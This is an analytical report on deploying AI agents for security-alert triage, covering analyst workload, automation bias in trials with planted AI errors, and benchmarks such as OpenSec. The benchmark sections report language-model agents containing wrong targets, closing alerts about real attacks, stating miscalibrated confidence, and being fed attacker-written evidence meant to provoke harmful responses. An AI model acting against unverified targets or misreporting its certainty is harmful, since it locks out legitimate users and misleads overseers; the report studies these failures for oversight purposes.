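But the rarity of real attacks also makes an agent's closures look better than they are. Suppose three of 3,000 alerts belong to real attacks, and the agent escalates 150 alerts and closes 2,850. If it wrongly closes all three, 99.9% of its closures are still correct. A vendor could therefore advertise 99.9% accuracy on closed alerts for an agent that missed every attack. The buyer needs to know what share of the real attacks the agent escalated, and measuring that requires someone to know which alerts were real.

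### Five hundred hours of work a day

The time an analyst needs to check an alert is uncertain. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the costs of using language models in SOCs, notes that there is no standard way to measure analysts' effort. Based on practitioners' experience, it assumes a low-severity alert takes ten minutes: two for triage, five for analysis and three for documentation. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour, or five minutes each.

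If a SOC receives 3,000 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 500 hours a day. That would require about 63 analysts working eight-hour shifts without breaks. If an agent handles the alerts first and escalates 5% of them, analysts check 150 and never see the other 2,850. Checking those 150 takes 25 hours, or just over three analysts' shifts.

| Minutes per alert | All 3,000 alerts | The 150 escalated | 5% of the 2,850 closures |
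|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 hours | 12.5 hours | 12 hours |
| 10 | 500 hours | 25 hours | 24 hours |
| 30 | 1,500 hours | 75 hours | 71 hours |

The escalated alerts will probably be harder than average, so the bottom row may be the realistic one for them, but 75 hours is still far less than 500.

The 2,850 unseen closures should be compared with what happens now. If 63% of alerts go unaddressed, nobody looks at about 1,890 of the 3,000. Suppose again that three alerts are real. Analysts who read 37% of the queue at random would see about one of them, while an agent that escalates 90% of real attacks would pass on 2.7 on average. The true gap is smaller because analysts start with the alerts that look most serious. But if most alerts go unread, an agent does not have to be very good to improve on current practice.

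Some evidence suggests that automation can close harmless alerts. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of language-model agents for triage, cites earlier systems that did this with few misses and greatly reduced the work involved. One of them learned by imitating analysts' decisions, and a system trained that way can also learn to close alerts by mistake, as the analysts did.

However, some of the overload moves to approvals. An agent that investigates all 3,000 alerts, including the 1,890 that people used to ignore, will find more cases for containment, and each may need a person's permission. If the analyst with 200 requests spent ten minutes on each, the time a low-severity alert gets, reviewing them all would take 33 hours.

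The rest of the work moves to audits, because the SOC has to look for wrongly closed alerts. Rechecking 5% of the closures would take 24 hours of analyst time a day, nearly as much as the 25 hours needed for escalations, and would find on average only one in 20 of the mistakes. A SOC that cuts its staff to cover only the escalations has no time for these audits.

Adding human review also does not always improve security. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a SOC in which analysts check a growing share of the alerts. Raising that share from 12% to 100% lowers the rate of false alarms that lead to action from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also lowers the share of attacks detected from 97.1% to 88.5%. The drop in detection follows almost entirely from the assumption that analysts are right 90% of the time. The tools detect 98.4% of attacks, and 0.984 × 0.90 is about 0.885.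 Real analysts may be more or less accurate than the model assumes.

### Does fatigue itself make analysts less accurate?

Even when analysts have time to read an alert, fatigue might make their decisions about it worse. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines a SOC as having alert fatigue when any of three quantities exceeds what it can tolerate: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, or the loss of accuracy during a shift. This loss is ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is the analyst's accuracy after t hours.

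Only the third quantity shows people getting worse as they work, and it has the least evidence. Ndichu and colleagues rely on accounts from analysts and other practitioners, including Alahmadi's interviews, for the decline in analysts' decisions.

Axelsson had complained that nobody had studied how security staff cope with false alarms. The most relevant experiment, Layman and Roden's *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), varied the share of false alerts, not the number of alerts. It gave each of 51 participants, recruited at a university, 50 simulated alerts about users who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Participants did not know the false alarm rate and got no feedback.

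The typical participant caught about 85% of the real attacks in either group, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and the median share of its escalations that were correct was only 33%, compared with 80% in the other group. Most of this gap again follows from Bayes' rule rather than from worse judgment. Suppose a participant escalates 80% of real attacks and 25% of false alarms. With 25 of each, 76% of the escalations are correct. With seven real attacks and 43 false alarms, only 34% of the same participant's escalations are correct. Both groups judged about three-quarters of all alerts correctly.

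Layman and Roden show that false alarms take up time, but not that they wear people down. The sessions lasted about an hour. Participants sped up as they went along, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they were learning or getting tired. A 14% share of real attacks is also far higher than in a working SOC. Layman and Roden mention an earlier study by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails when only about 1% were malicious. Because the effect comes from rarity, it could affect even an analyst who is rested and has plenty of time.

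Stronger evidence of decline over time comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, in which people watch for rare signals. According to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (2023), performance typically starts to drop within 15 minutes, or after as little as eight minutes in demanding conditions. SOC work is similar in some ways, but opening records and phoning an accountant is more varied than watching a screen. Little research has tested the effect of this difference. In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (2023), Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas set out to simulate SOC work and found that the only existing simulations in the literature belonged to the US Air Force.

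Researchers have studied alert fatigue for longer in medicine than in security. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible mechanisms, overload from too much work and desensitization from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Hiring more analysts would reduce overload, but it would do little about desensitization if each analyst still saw the same benign alert every day. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. The study compared different nurses at one point in time and relied partly on their own reports, so it cannot establish that the alerts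 were the cause.

There is better evidence that analysts complain of burnout than that burnout causes mistakes. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 report by the research firm Forrester in which 51% of 2,303 security staff surveyed felt their team was overwhelmed. Alahmadi and colleagues cite earlier research that traced burnout partly to management, including how SOCs assess analysts. Some SOCs judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which gives even well-rested analysts a reason to hurry.

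Fatigue probably lowers accuracy in SOCs, given the vigilance research, but nobody knows by how much. A SOC could find out by planting comparable test alerts in the first and last hours of real shifts and comparing the catch rates.

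## Do analysts notice when the AI is wrong?

Even a rested analyst with ten minutes for an alert can misjudge it if an AI agent has already given an answer. The best experiment so far is Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the professional analysts who saw that verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those who saw no verdict. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, seeing the verdict made no clear difference. Few other studies test analysts on cases where the AI is wrong, so much of the evidence comes from this one trial.

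### Following bad advice and failing to look

The reasons people let automated mistakes through include automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions, and complacency, which means checking an automated system less when it usually works. Suppose the agent attributes the accountant's odd login to a holiday. An analyst with automation bias sees that the travel calendar is empty but accepts the explanation anyway, while a complacent analyst never opens the calendar because the agent has been right for weeks.

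Researchers usually divide the resulting errors into two types. As *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes, people make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. These labels are easy to confuse in a SOC. If the agent marks a real attack "benign" and the analyst agrees, an attack is missed, but the error is one of commission because the analyst followed bad advice. If the agent's report never mentions a new mailbox rule that forwards invoices, and the analyst doesn't look for one, the error is one of omission.

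The standard review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do on most SOC shifts. Both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. But much of the older research comes from aviation and similar monitoring work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so error rates from cockpits can't be assumed to apply to SOCs.

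### What Microsoft's trial measured

Microsoft's agent reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious and decides whether they are malicious. Bono works for Microsoft, so the study is a vendor's study of its own product, but it tests what happens when the agent is wrong.

The participants, 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft, each judged 25 real emails. A control group of 52 worked unaided. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for every email. The remaining 59 got the emails sorted by the agent, with the ones it judged malicious first, but did not know an agent was involved.

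The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the trial, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts and adding plausible explanations for the new ones. Each analyst's queue contained one harmless email whose verdict had been changed to "malicious" and one malicious email whose verdict had been changed to "not malicious". Analysts who saw the verdicts also knew that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

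| Agent's verdict | Correct answers, unaided | Correct answers, verdict shown | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 82% | 88% | 0.367 |
| "Not malicious", correct | 65% | 86% | 0.009 |
| "Malicious", planted error | 52% | 46% | 0.568 |
| "Not malicious", planted error | 83% | 54% | 0.001 |

The last row, which is the most important, shows that analysts caught 54% of the emails the AI had wrongly called "safe", while similar analysts working alone caught 83% of them. These rates are based on small numbers, about 26 misses among 56 people and nine among 52. Analysts who saw the verdict missed these emails at 2.7 times the rate of those who didn't, but the data would fit any ratio from about 1.4 to 5. The two groups also saw the emails in different orders. Bono doesn't report the third group's results on the planted errors, which would have separated the effect of the verdict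 from the effect of the order.

Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and analysts using the agent spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group. But they still accepted 54% of its wrong "malicious" verdicts. Unaided analysts called 48% of the same emails malicious, so most of the errors probably happened because the emails were hard to judge. The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable bias, however. The agent's verdict could have raised the error rate by as much as 25 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 13.

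Given what the analysts knew, deferring to a "safe" verdict was fairly sensible. Of 100 such verdicts, 95 are right, and seeing them prevents about 20 false alarms (95 × 0.21). Seeing the five wrong ones causes about 1.5 extra missed threats (5 × 0.29). Deferring is therefore worthwhile unless a missed threat does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. In the trial's scoring, which determined part of the analysts' pay, spotting a malicious email earned only four times as many points as clearing a harmless one. At a real company, a missed phishing email can do far more harm than this scoring implies, and deferring would then be a mistake.

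### Should anybody review the agent's closures?

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono argues that the trial supports this design. If analysts mostly agree with the agent's "safe" verdicts, reviewing them takes time and adds little protection.

The same figures also suggest that analysts working with the agent could stop fewer threats than unaided analysts, who stopped 79%. Suppose the agent flags 80% of malicious emails, close to what Microsoft has measured internally. If analysts see only the flagged emails and confirm 88% of the malicious ones, the company stops about 70% of the threats. If they also review the emails the agent closed and catch 54% of its misses, the company stops about 81%.

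So the review has some value, and the trial gives a rough idea of how long it takes. Analysts spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but they only add up as minutes.) In Microsoft's live operations, about 12% of reported emails are malicious. At that rate, analysts would spend roughly two hours reading about 69 closed emails to recover one threat. A bank might gladly spend that time, but a small firm with one analyst probably couldn't. The 54% might also fall in live work, where wrong closures are rarer than they were in the trial.

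The answer changes if the agent misses more attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports tests in which a language model closed about 90% of false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included part of an attack. Leaving closures like those unread would be reckless, even if reviewers caught only half of the mistakes.

### Analysts question alarms more than all-clears

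Trials with planted errors last about an hour. The best source on behavior over months of ordinary work is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers worked as Tier 1 analysts at a university's SOC for 14 months and built an AI assistant for it. The assistant investigates an alert and drafts the closing report, but it cannot change anything on the network. Six of the SOC's more experienced analysts, none of whom were researchers on the study, used it voluntarily on 108 tickets between late April and July 2026.

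The analysts reused at least some of the assistant's text in 98 of the 108 reports, often almost word for word, but they accepted its verdict in only 72 tickets and deleted its recommended action in 34. An auditor who measured only how much text they copied would badly underestimate how often they disagreed with the assistant.

| Assistant's draft verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
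|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts lowered the severity of the AI's verdict in 34 tickets and raised it in two, and they accepted every "benign" draft. This resembles Microsoft's result, in which analysts shown a "malicious" verdict judged about as well as unaided colleagues but deferred to "safe" verdicts.

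It could also mean that the analysts were right. Most alerts are harmless, and these analysts knew their university. Of the 26 uncertain drafts that they closed as benign, 15 involved a type of network tunnel that students there often set up. The assistant had no way to look that up. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have the tickets independently rechecked, so nobody knows whether any of the 38 benign verdicts missed a real attack.

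The analysts caught one clear mistake. An alert about a Windows computer included a link to documentation about a known piece of malware, and the assistant wrongly reported that the malware was on that computer. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. In the other six tickets where the assistant said "malicious" and the analyst said "benign", Banstola and colleagues thought the evidence could support either answer.

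The tickets also contain some of the only evidence on omissions. In 12 tickets, analysts added evidence that the assistant had failed to gather, and in four they told it that it had missed a step. So analysts sometimes notice what an AI report leaves out, but any gaps they overlooked don't appear in the records. Analysts also deleted the assistant's statement that it was unsure in 26 tickets, so an auditor who reads only the closing report would not learn of the doubt.

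### Most other studies measured speed

An earlier Microsoft study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), compared organizations that adopted the company's Security Copilot with others that had not. Three months after adoption, the adopters took about 30% less time to resolve an incident than the comparison group. Bono, Grana and Xu acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in other ways. Resolution time is also a poor measure of oversight, because an analyst who wrongly closes an incident in a minute shortens the average.

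In the simulated investigations in Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025), analysts who used a product from the vendor Dropzone AI finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate than analysts without it. The published summary doesn't give separate results for cases in which the product was wrong, and an overall average can hide a serious weakness in those cases. In Microsoft's trial, for example, showing analysts the agent's verdict greatly improved their performance on the many emails it got right. In an average, that gain would outweigh the harm on the few it got wrong.

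Ndichu and colleagues summarize a field study of 45 analysts at one organization who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common use was to understand, analyze or write computer commands, which made up 31% of queries, and 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations. These figures suggest that many analysts used the model more for reference than for judgment, but they don't show whether the analysts noticed bad answers.

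Error data was already scarce in 2024, when Tilbury and Flowerday reviewed 48 articles for *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* and described the field as dominated by technical approaches. Developers mostly publish studies of how well a tool performs, and far fewer studies of how analysts respond to its mistakes.

### Are experts less easily misled?

Laboratory studies may well exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend and could earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Other studies that tested experts in this way did find bias, but it was much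 weaker.

Bono's trial meets most of these conditions, and the bias was still large. The participants were professional analysts who judged real emails, their pay depended partly on accuracy, and they knew that one "safe" verdict in 20 was wrong. But they also earned more for working faster, and no employer would be harmed if they missed a malicious email. Analysts who have to sign the closing report might be more careful.

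Long experience may not help much either. In Bono's analysis, analysts with less than a year of experience found 8–9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than other analysts. Bono suggests that juniors spend more of their day on reported phishing. If so, recent practice at the specific task matters more than seniority, and a senior analyst who only approves an agent's decisions may get little of it. Seniority doesn't fully protect people in other fields either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, uses examples from Airbus and Boeing cockpits to argue that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

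People who doubt the AI may still not know the right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions outside security on which the model had low confidence. Participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly 29% of the time. An analyst who refuses a containment request doesn't have to supply a better answer immediately, but somebody still has to work out whether there is an intruder.

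### Distrust also causes missed attacks

Ignoring good advice, which researchers call disuse, is a failure too. In Microsoft's trial, unaided analysts labelled 35% of the harmless emails malicious, while analysts who saw the agent's verdict mislabelled 14% of them. An analyst who always ignored the agent would presumably do about as badly as the unaided group, and the extra false alarms would take time away from real attacks.

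In one experiment, rejecting correct advice from an AI was a more common mistake than following wrong advice. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, gave 58 people who were not professional analysts a language model to help them judge emails or network traffic. Participants kept a wrong answer despite correct advice from the model in 14 cases, and abandoned a right answer because of wrong advice in eight. In another 28 cases, they corrected a mistake on the model's advice. These counts leave out participants who kept a right answer despite wrong advice, so they don't show how often people noticed that the model was wrong. The models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are also several generations old.

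In the email task, Tariq and colleagues found that the odds of a participant following the model's answer were almost five times higher when the wording was confident. Confident wording is therefore risky when the model is wrong, but cautious wording can lead people to ignore a correct answer.

People may also decide early whether to trust a tool and then not revise that opinion. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people triage simulated alerts with an AI's help. Some came to accept its recommendations with less and less scrutiny. Others saw a misleading recommendation early and kept overriding the AI even after it improved. Malamas and Koutras also cite a 2025 interview study of professionals by Hagen and colleagues for the same two patterns.

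This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Malamas and Koutras do not report how many people took part or how large the effects were, and not all the participants were analysts. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. If so, it's hard to see how different early experiences could explain why some participants trusted the AI and others didn't. Perhaps some were more skeptical to begin with.

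Analysts in real SOCs have also underused AI tools. In the first four weeks after Banstola and colleagues released their assistant, analysts used it on only three tickets, and one analyst insisted on repeating the assistant's lookups by hand. Use rose sharply after the assistant's drafts included screenshots of the original sources. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites another deployed tool that was built to explain its reasoning, but analysts used it little and it did not make them more accurate.

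Some of this distrust is justified. According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), 63% of practitioners in this year's SANS AI survey reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including confident answers that turned out to be wrong. In *Humans and Automation*, another review, Tilbury and Flowerday recommend that analysts rely on tools that work well and be wary of inconsistent ones. Analysts can follow this sensible advice only if somebody measures how well the tools work and tells them the results.

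### What analysts want, and what they admit to

Analysts may not want the role that most oversight policies give them. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be entirely human or fully automated rather than shared between the two. An approval gate makes the task shared. The survey measured preferences, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that shared work goes badly, but people who dislike checking seem less likely to do it carefully.

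Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organizations. The practitioners rated five risks of language models, including hallucination and data leaks, and generally rated over-reliance highest. A few admitted that they don't always verify the model's output. One SOC manager said complacency sets in when staff find that the tool works, skip a review because skipping is easier, and keep skipping reviews until the model is making decisions without anyone having noticed the change.

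The interviewees blamed time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and feeling less responsible for shared decisions. Some also thought that only experts can reliably spot the model's errors, which is a problem if, as others expected, junior staff benefit most from using it. These opinions come from people who do the work, but Thurner and colleagues did not test them.

Most of the interviewees wanted models to err toward raising false alarms and to leave the final check to people. Microsoft's trial gives this some support, since analysts seem to examine "malicious" verdicts more independently than "safe" ones. A cautious agent would make more of its mistakes in the "malicious" verdicts, but it would also give analysts more to read. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, so a SOC could make its agent too cautious.

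### Will analysts keep the skills to check?

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described a longer-term problem in automated industrial plants. Operators who rarely do a task by hand get worse at it, but they still have to take over when the automation fails, which is when the task is hardest. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarizes another of Bainbridge's points, that automation leaves people to monitor, which is the role they are worst at.

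In a SOC, this could affect newcomers most. Analysts learn what normal activity looks like by triaging thousands of dull alerts. If an agent takes over that work, future reviewers may never learn enough to doubt it. One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed compared this to the decline of map reading, and expected SOCs to have a generation that cannot work without language models.

So far this is a prediction, because none of these SOC studies measured analysts' unaided accuracy before and after a long period of working with an agent. Tariq and colleagues found some evidence against it, because participants who began with the model's help continued to improve when they later worked alone. But participants who began alone improved too, and each person judged only six emails, so the improvement may have come from practice. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on other office work in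 which fluent AI help left people feeling that they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues offered their assistant only to analysts whom managers judged more experienced, to reduce the risk that users would miss its errors. These analysts had all worked there for at least six months. As a useful side effect, newcomers still learned triage by hand. A SOC that gives all its Tier 1 work to an agent will have to train its future reviewers some other way, or hire them from places where people still do that work.

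## How often do AI agents act against the wrong target?

In Microsoft's trial, analysts accepted nearly half of the agent's wrong "safe" verdicts, so it matters how often the agent is wrong. Vendors usually report accuracy. Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, a customer story about a security provider, reports 95% accuracy across 1,000 investigations, "matching top SOC analysts", and says that 99.3% of threats were contained at first contact. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how many legitimate accounts or machines the system cut off. An accuracy of 95% leaves about 50 faulty investigations, which could be missed attacks, false containments or harmless mistakes in a report.

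An agent can also classify an alert correctly and still do damage. Suppose it concludes that somebody has stolen an accountant's password, which is true, and suspends the account. It then isolates the finance server because the accountant's laptop connects to it every day, and blocks the domain of a supplier whose invoice was in the mailbox. The last two actions are false containments, but a test that scores only the verdict on the alert would give this agent full marks.

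An accuracy that is acceptable for sorting alerts may be far too low for acting on them. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an incident-response agent on 794 cases derived from 129 anonymized incident patterns. The agent recognized 97.1% of the real attacks but rejected only 73.4% of the false alarms, which is within the 70–80% range the paper gives for human analysts. Suppose a SOC lets this agent contain every attack it judges to be real, and 10 of the next 1,000 alerts come from attacks. The agent would act on nearly all 10, but also on about 263 of the 990 false alarms. A person with the same accuracy would misjudge just as many alerts, but could check with the affected user before locking an account.

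### How OpenSec tests restraint

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured wrong actions directly by giving language models containment tools in a simulated company and recording how the models used them. Each episode is one intrusion, with another language model playing the attacker. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to other machines, reads data, and tries to send the data out. It has some choice of route but must follow these five stages in order, and it keeps advancing unless the agent contains it.

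The agent has 15 steps. It can search logs, open emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains and reset user accounts, and it finishes by submitting a report. Each piece of evidence has a trust label, from untrusted to verified. Attackers write some of the evidence an agent reads, such as phishing emails, and can use it to try to provoke a harmful response.

The containment score compares the actions the agent executed with the true course of the attack, and the agent's report doesn't affect it. If the agent isolates a healthy server, that counts as a mistake even if its report then describes the intrusion perfectly.

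Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of episodes.

| Model | Episodes with any containment, of 40 | Episodes with at least one wrong target | Containment actions that followed a check of trusted evidence about the target | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 (82.5%) | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 (65%) | 54.2% | 9.0 |
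| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 (57.5%) | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 (45%) | 39.2% | 10.6 |

According to Barnes, every model correctly identified the real threat when it acted, but often also acted against something else.

### What an 82.5% false positive rate means here

The figures in the third column, which Barnes calls "false positive rates", are the percentage of episodes in which a model acted against at least one wrong target. GPT-5.2's rate of 82.5% means that it did so in 33 of its 40 episodes, not that 82.5% of its actions were wrong.

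The share of wrong actions was much lower. Barnes reports between 0.42 and 0.44 wrong containment actions for every correct one, a ratio that the paper calls "blast radius", although the term usually means how much of an organization one action can disrupt. At 0.43, about 30% of actions are wrong (0.43 ÷ 1.43). If an agent takes five actions in an episode, and each has a separate 30% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is

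1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

Real mistakes aren't independent, and Barnes doesn't report how many actions each model took, but this shows how both figures could describe the same agent. An error rate of 30% per action is still very high for an agent that isolates machines.

When the four models acted, they hit a wrong target at similar rates, which suggests that they differed mainly in how readily they acted and less in how well they chose their targets. Sonnet 4.5 hit a wrong target in 18 of the 25 episodes where it acted (72%), compared with 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. It looks the most careful because it contained nothing in the other 15 episodes, and inaction lowers the overall false positive rate. Since every episode simulates a real intrusion, that inaction also left 15 attackers free to continue.

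Sonnet 4.5 also waited much longer than GPT-5.2 before acting, yet it was hardly more likely to have checked trusted evidence about the target. An agent might, for example, spend ten steps reading about the accountant's account and then isolate a server it has never looked up. A long investigation doesn't guarantee evidence about the particular target, so a SOC that wants such evidence before an agent acts has to require it.

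### How far to trust these results

The estimates are quite uncertain because each model had only 40 episodes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 93% for GPT-5.2 and from about 29% to 62% for Sonnet 4.5. The difference between those two is probably real, but the samples are too small to tell whether Sonnet 4.5 did better than Gemini 3.

The intervals may be too narrow, because the 40 episodes may not be independent. The paper describes 60 evaluation scenarios, 20 of them standard difficulty, but then says that the evaluation used "the 40 standard-tier seeds". If Barnes ran each of the 20 scenarios twice, the 40 episodes provide less evidence than 40 different scenarios would.

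A human analyst with the same tools and a limit of 15 steps might also isolate too many machines, but nobody has measured how often, so there is no human baseline. Barnes based the thresholds for calling a model "partially calibrated" on how the models behaved, so the label only compares models with each other.

A more serious flaw in the overall score is that it has no penalty for failing to contain the attacker. A correct containment earns one point, and each wrong one loses half a point, up to a cap. DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest total, at 3.45, followed by GPT-5.2 at 3.07. Sonnet 4.5 came last with 2.37, even though it hit wrong targets in the fewest episodes. Barnes acknowledges the problem and says that the total is not enough to decide on deployment. The missing penalty also hides a possible advantage of acting early. In Barnes's sample episode, GPT-5.2 acted before the attacker had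 reached a second machine. Whether that justifies the extra mistakes depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

The models' readiness to act also depended on the test's design. Barnes noticed during development that models took fewer containment actions when the simulated evidence lacked realistic details about its origin. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which could have encouraged models to use them. OpenSec is good evidence that capable models can act too freely, but its percentages don't predict how often a commercial product will lock out the wrong person.

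### Newer models

Newer models have replaced the four in the paper. In *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), Barnes extends the test to eight models and finds wrong containment in 45% to 97.5% of episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked trusted evidence before 72.2% of its actions, the highest share of the eight and far more than Sonnet 4.5. It still acted against a wrong target in 92.5% of episodes, about twice the rate of Sonnet 4.5.

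This makes the checking rate a poor basis for choosing an agent, though checking may still be useful. An agent that takes many actions per episode can check most of them and still make a mistake on one of the rest. It could also open the right record and misread it. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index*, a public leaderboard, ranks six models by checking rate and shows the cost of false positives beside it. The same ranking would put Sonnet 4.6 first among the eight models in Barnes's later results.

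*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports a November 2026 simulation that used several language models, including Gemini 4. In one experiment, the simulation automatically isolated an account or machine whenever a model classified an alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence. Of the 16 containment actions a day, two hit legitimate targets, such as an engineer handling an incident. When the required confidence was raised to 95%, there were 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 hit legitimate targets.

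That is about one wrong action in eight, falling to one in eleven, well below OpenSec's 30%. But the simulated company had 200 employees and about 49 attacks a day, far more than any real company of that size. If attacks were ten times rarer and the harmless activity stayed the same, the same agent would take 1.4 correct actions a day instead of 14 but still take two wrong ones, so most of its actions would be wrong.

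The stricter threshold helped so little partly because the models' stated confidence was a weak guide to whether they were right. The usual measure of this is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Here N is the number of predictions, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The two commercial models in the simulation scored 0.25 and 0.18, so one of them did no better than always saying 50%. Some small models that the researcher had trained for the task stated 90% confidence in every answer, so a confidence threshold could not separate their right answers from their wrong ones. The safety of a product that acts when "confidence passes a set threshold", as Blackpoint Cyber's does, depends on how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Vendors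 can measure this, and buyers should ask for the result.

Averages can also hide bad runs. The security company Cisco tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort for SOC work. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* reports that more effort sometimes lowered the score, and that a combination with a strong median score could still produce an occasional weak run. Such a run may matter more than the median when an agent has permission to isolate servers.

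*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another new benchmark, found that agents also do too little. It gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten hacked cloud servers, along with the alerts and scan results, and asked for an investigation and a repair plan. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 72.4%, and no model found and fixed everything on any server. Models were better at finding the intruder's programs than the mechanisms that would let the intruder back in, and they tended to propose the obvious first fix and omit the rest. A SOC that relied on such a plan could declare a server clean while the intruder still had access. Language models scored the written plans, and every server had been hacked, so the results don't show whether these models would have left a healthy server alone.

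This evidence does not replace data from working SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed research on alert screening and found that only a small part of the 87 core studies had evidence from production or the field. Most relied on public benchmarks or simulations. A company that runs an agent already has the data to calculate a false-containment rate, since it can count the suspensions that its help desk later reversed as mistakes.

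### Agents that close real attacks

An agent that acts too readily in one setting can miss real attacks in another. In the *Dynamic Reasoning* simulation, automatic response contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes when a simulated person reviewed every alert. Automatic response contained fewer attacks largely because an agent that can close alerts will close some about real attacks. In the underlying triage tests, every alert was closed for between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks that the detection system had found, so analysts would never have learned of those attacks.

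The full version of the system reduced this loss with a fixed rule that sent the most serious alerts to analysts whatever the model concluded. The rule covered 102 of the 127 attacks detected over three simulated runs. Gemini 4 influenced the handling of the other 25 and lost none of them. It lost four on three new runs, so the absence of losses in the first three was partly luck.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how such mistakes happen. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity, including an attack, through a working SIEM and asked agents to investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. For each investigation, the agent started with a single alert and had to decide what to search for. They compared five common ways of organizing an agent's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, a model from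 April 2025. The best wrongly dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

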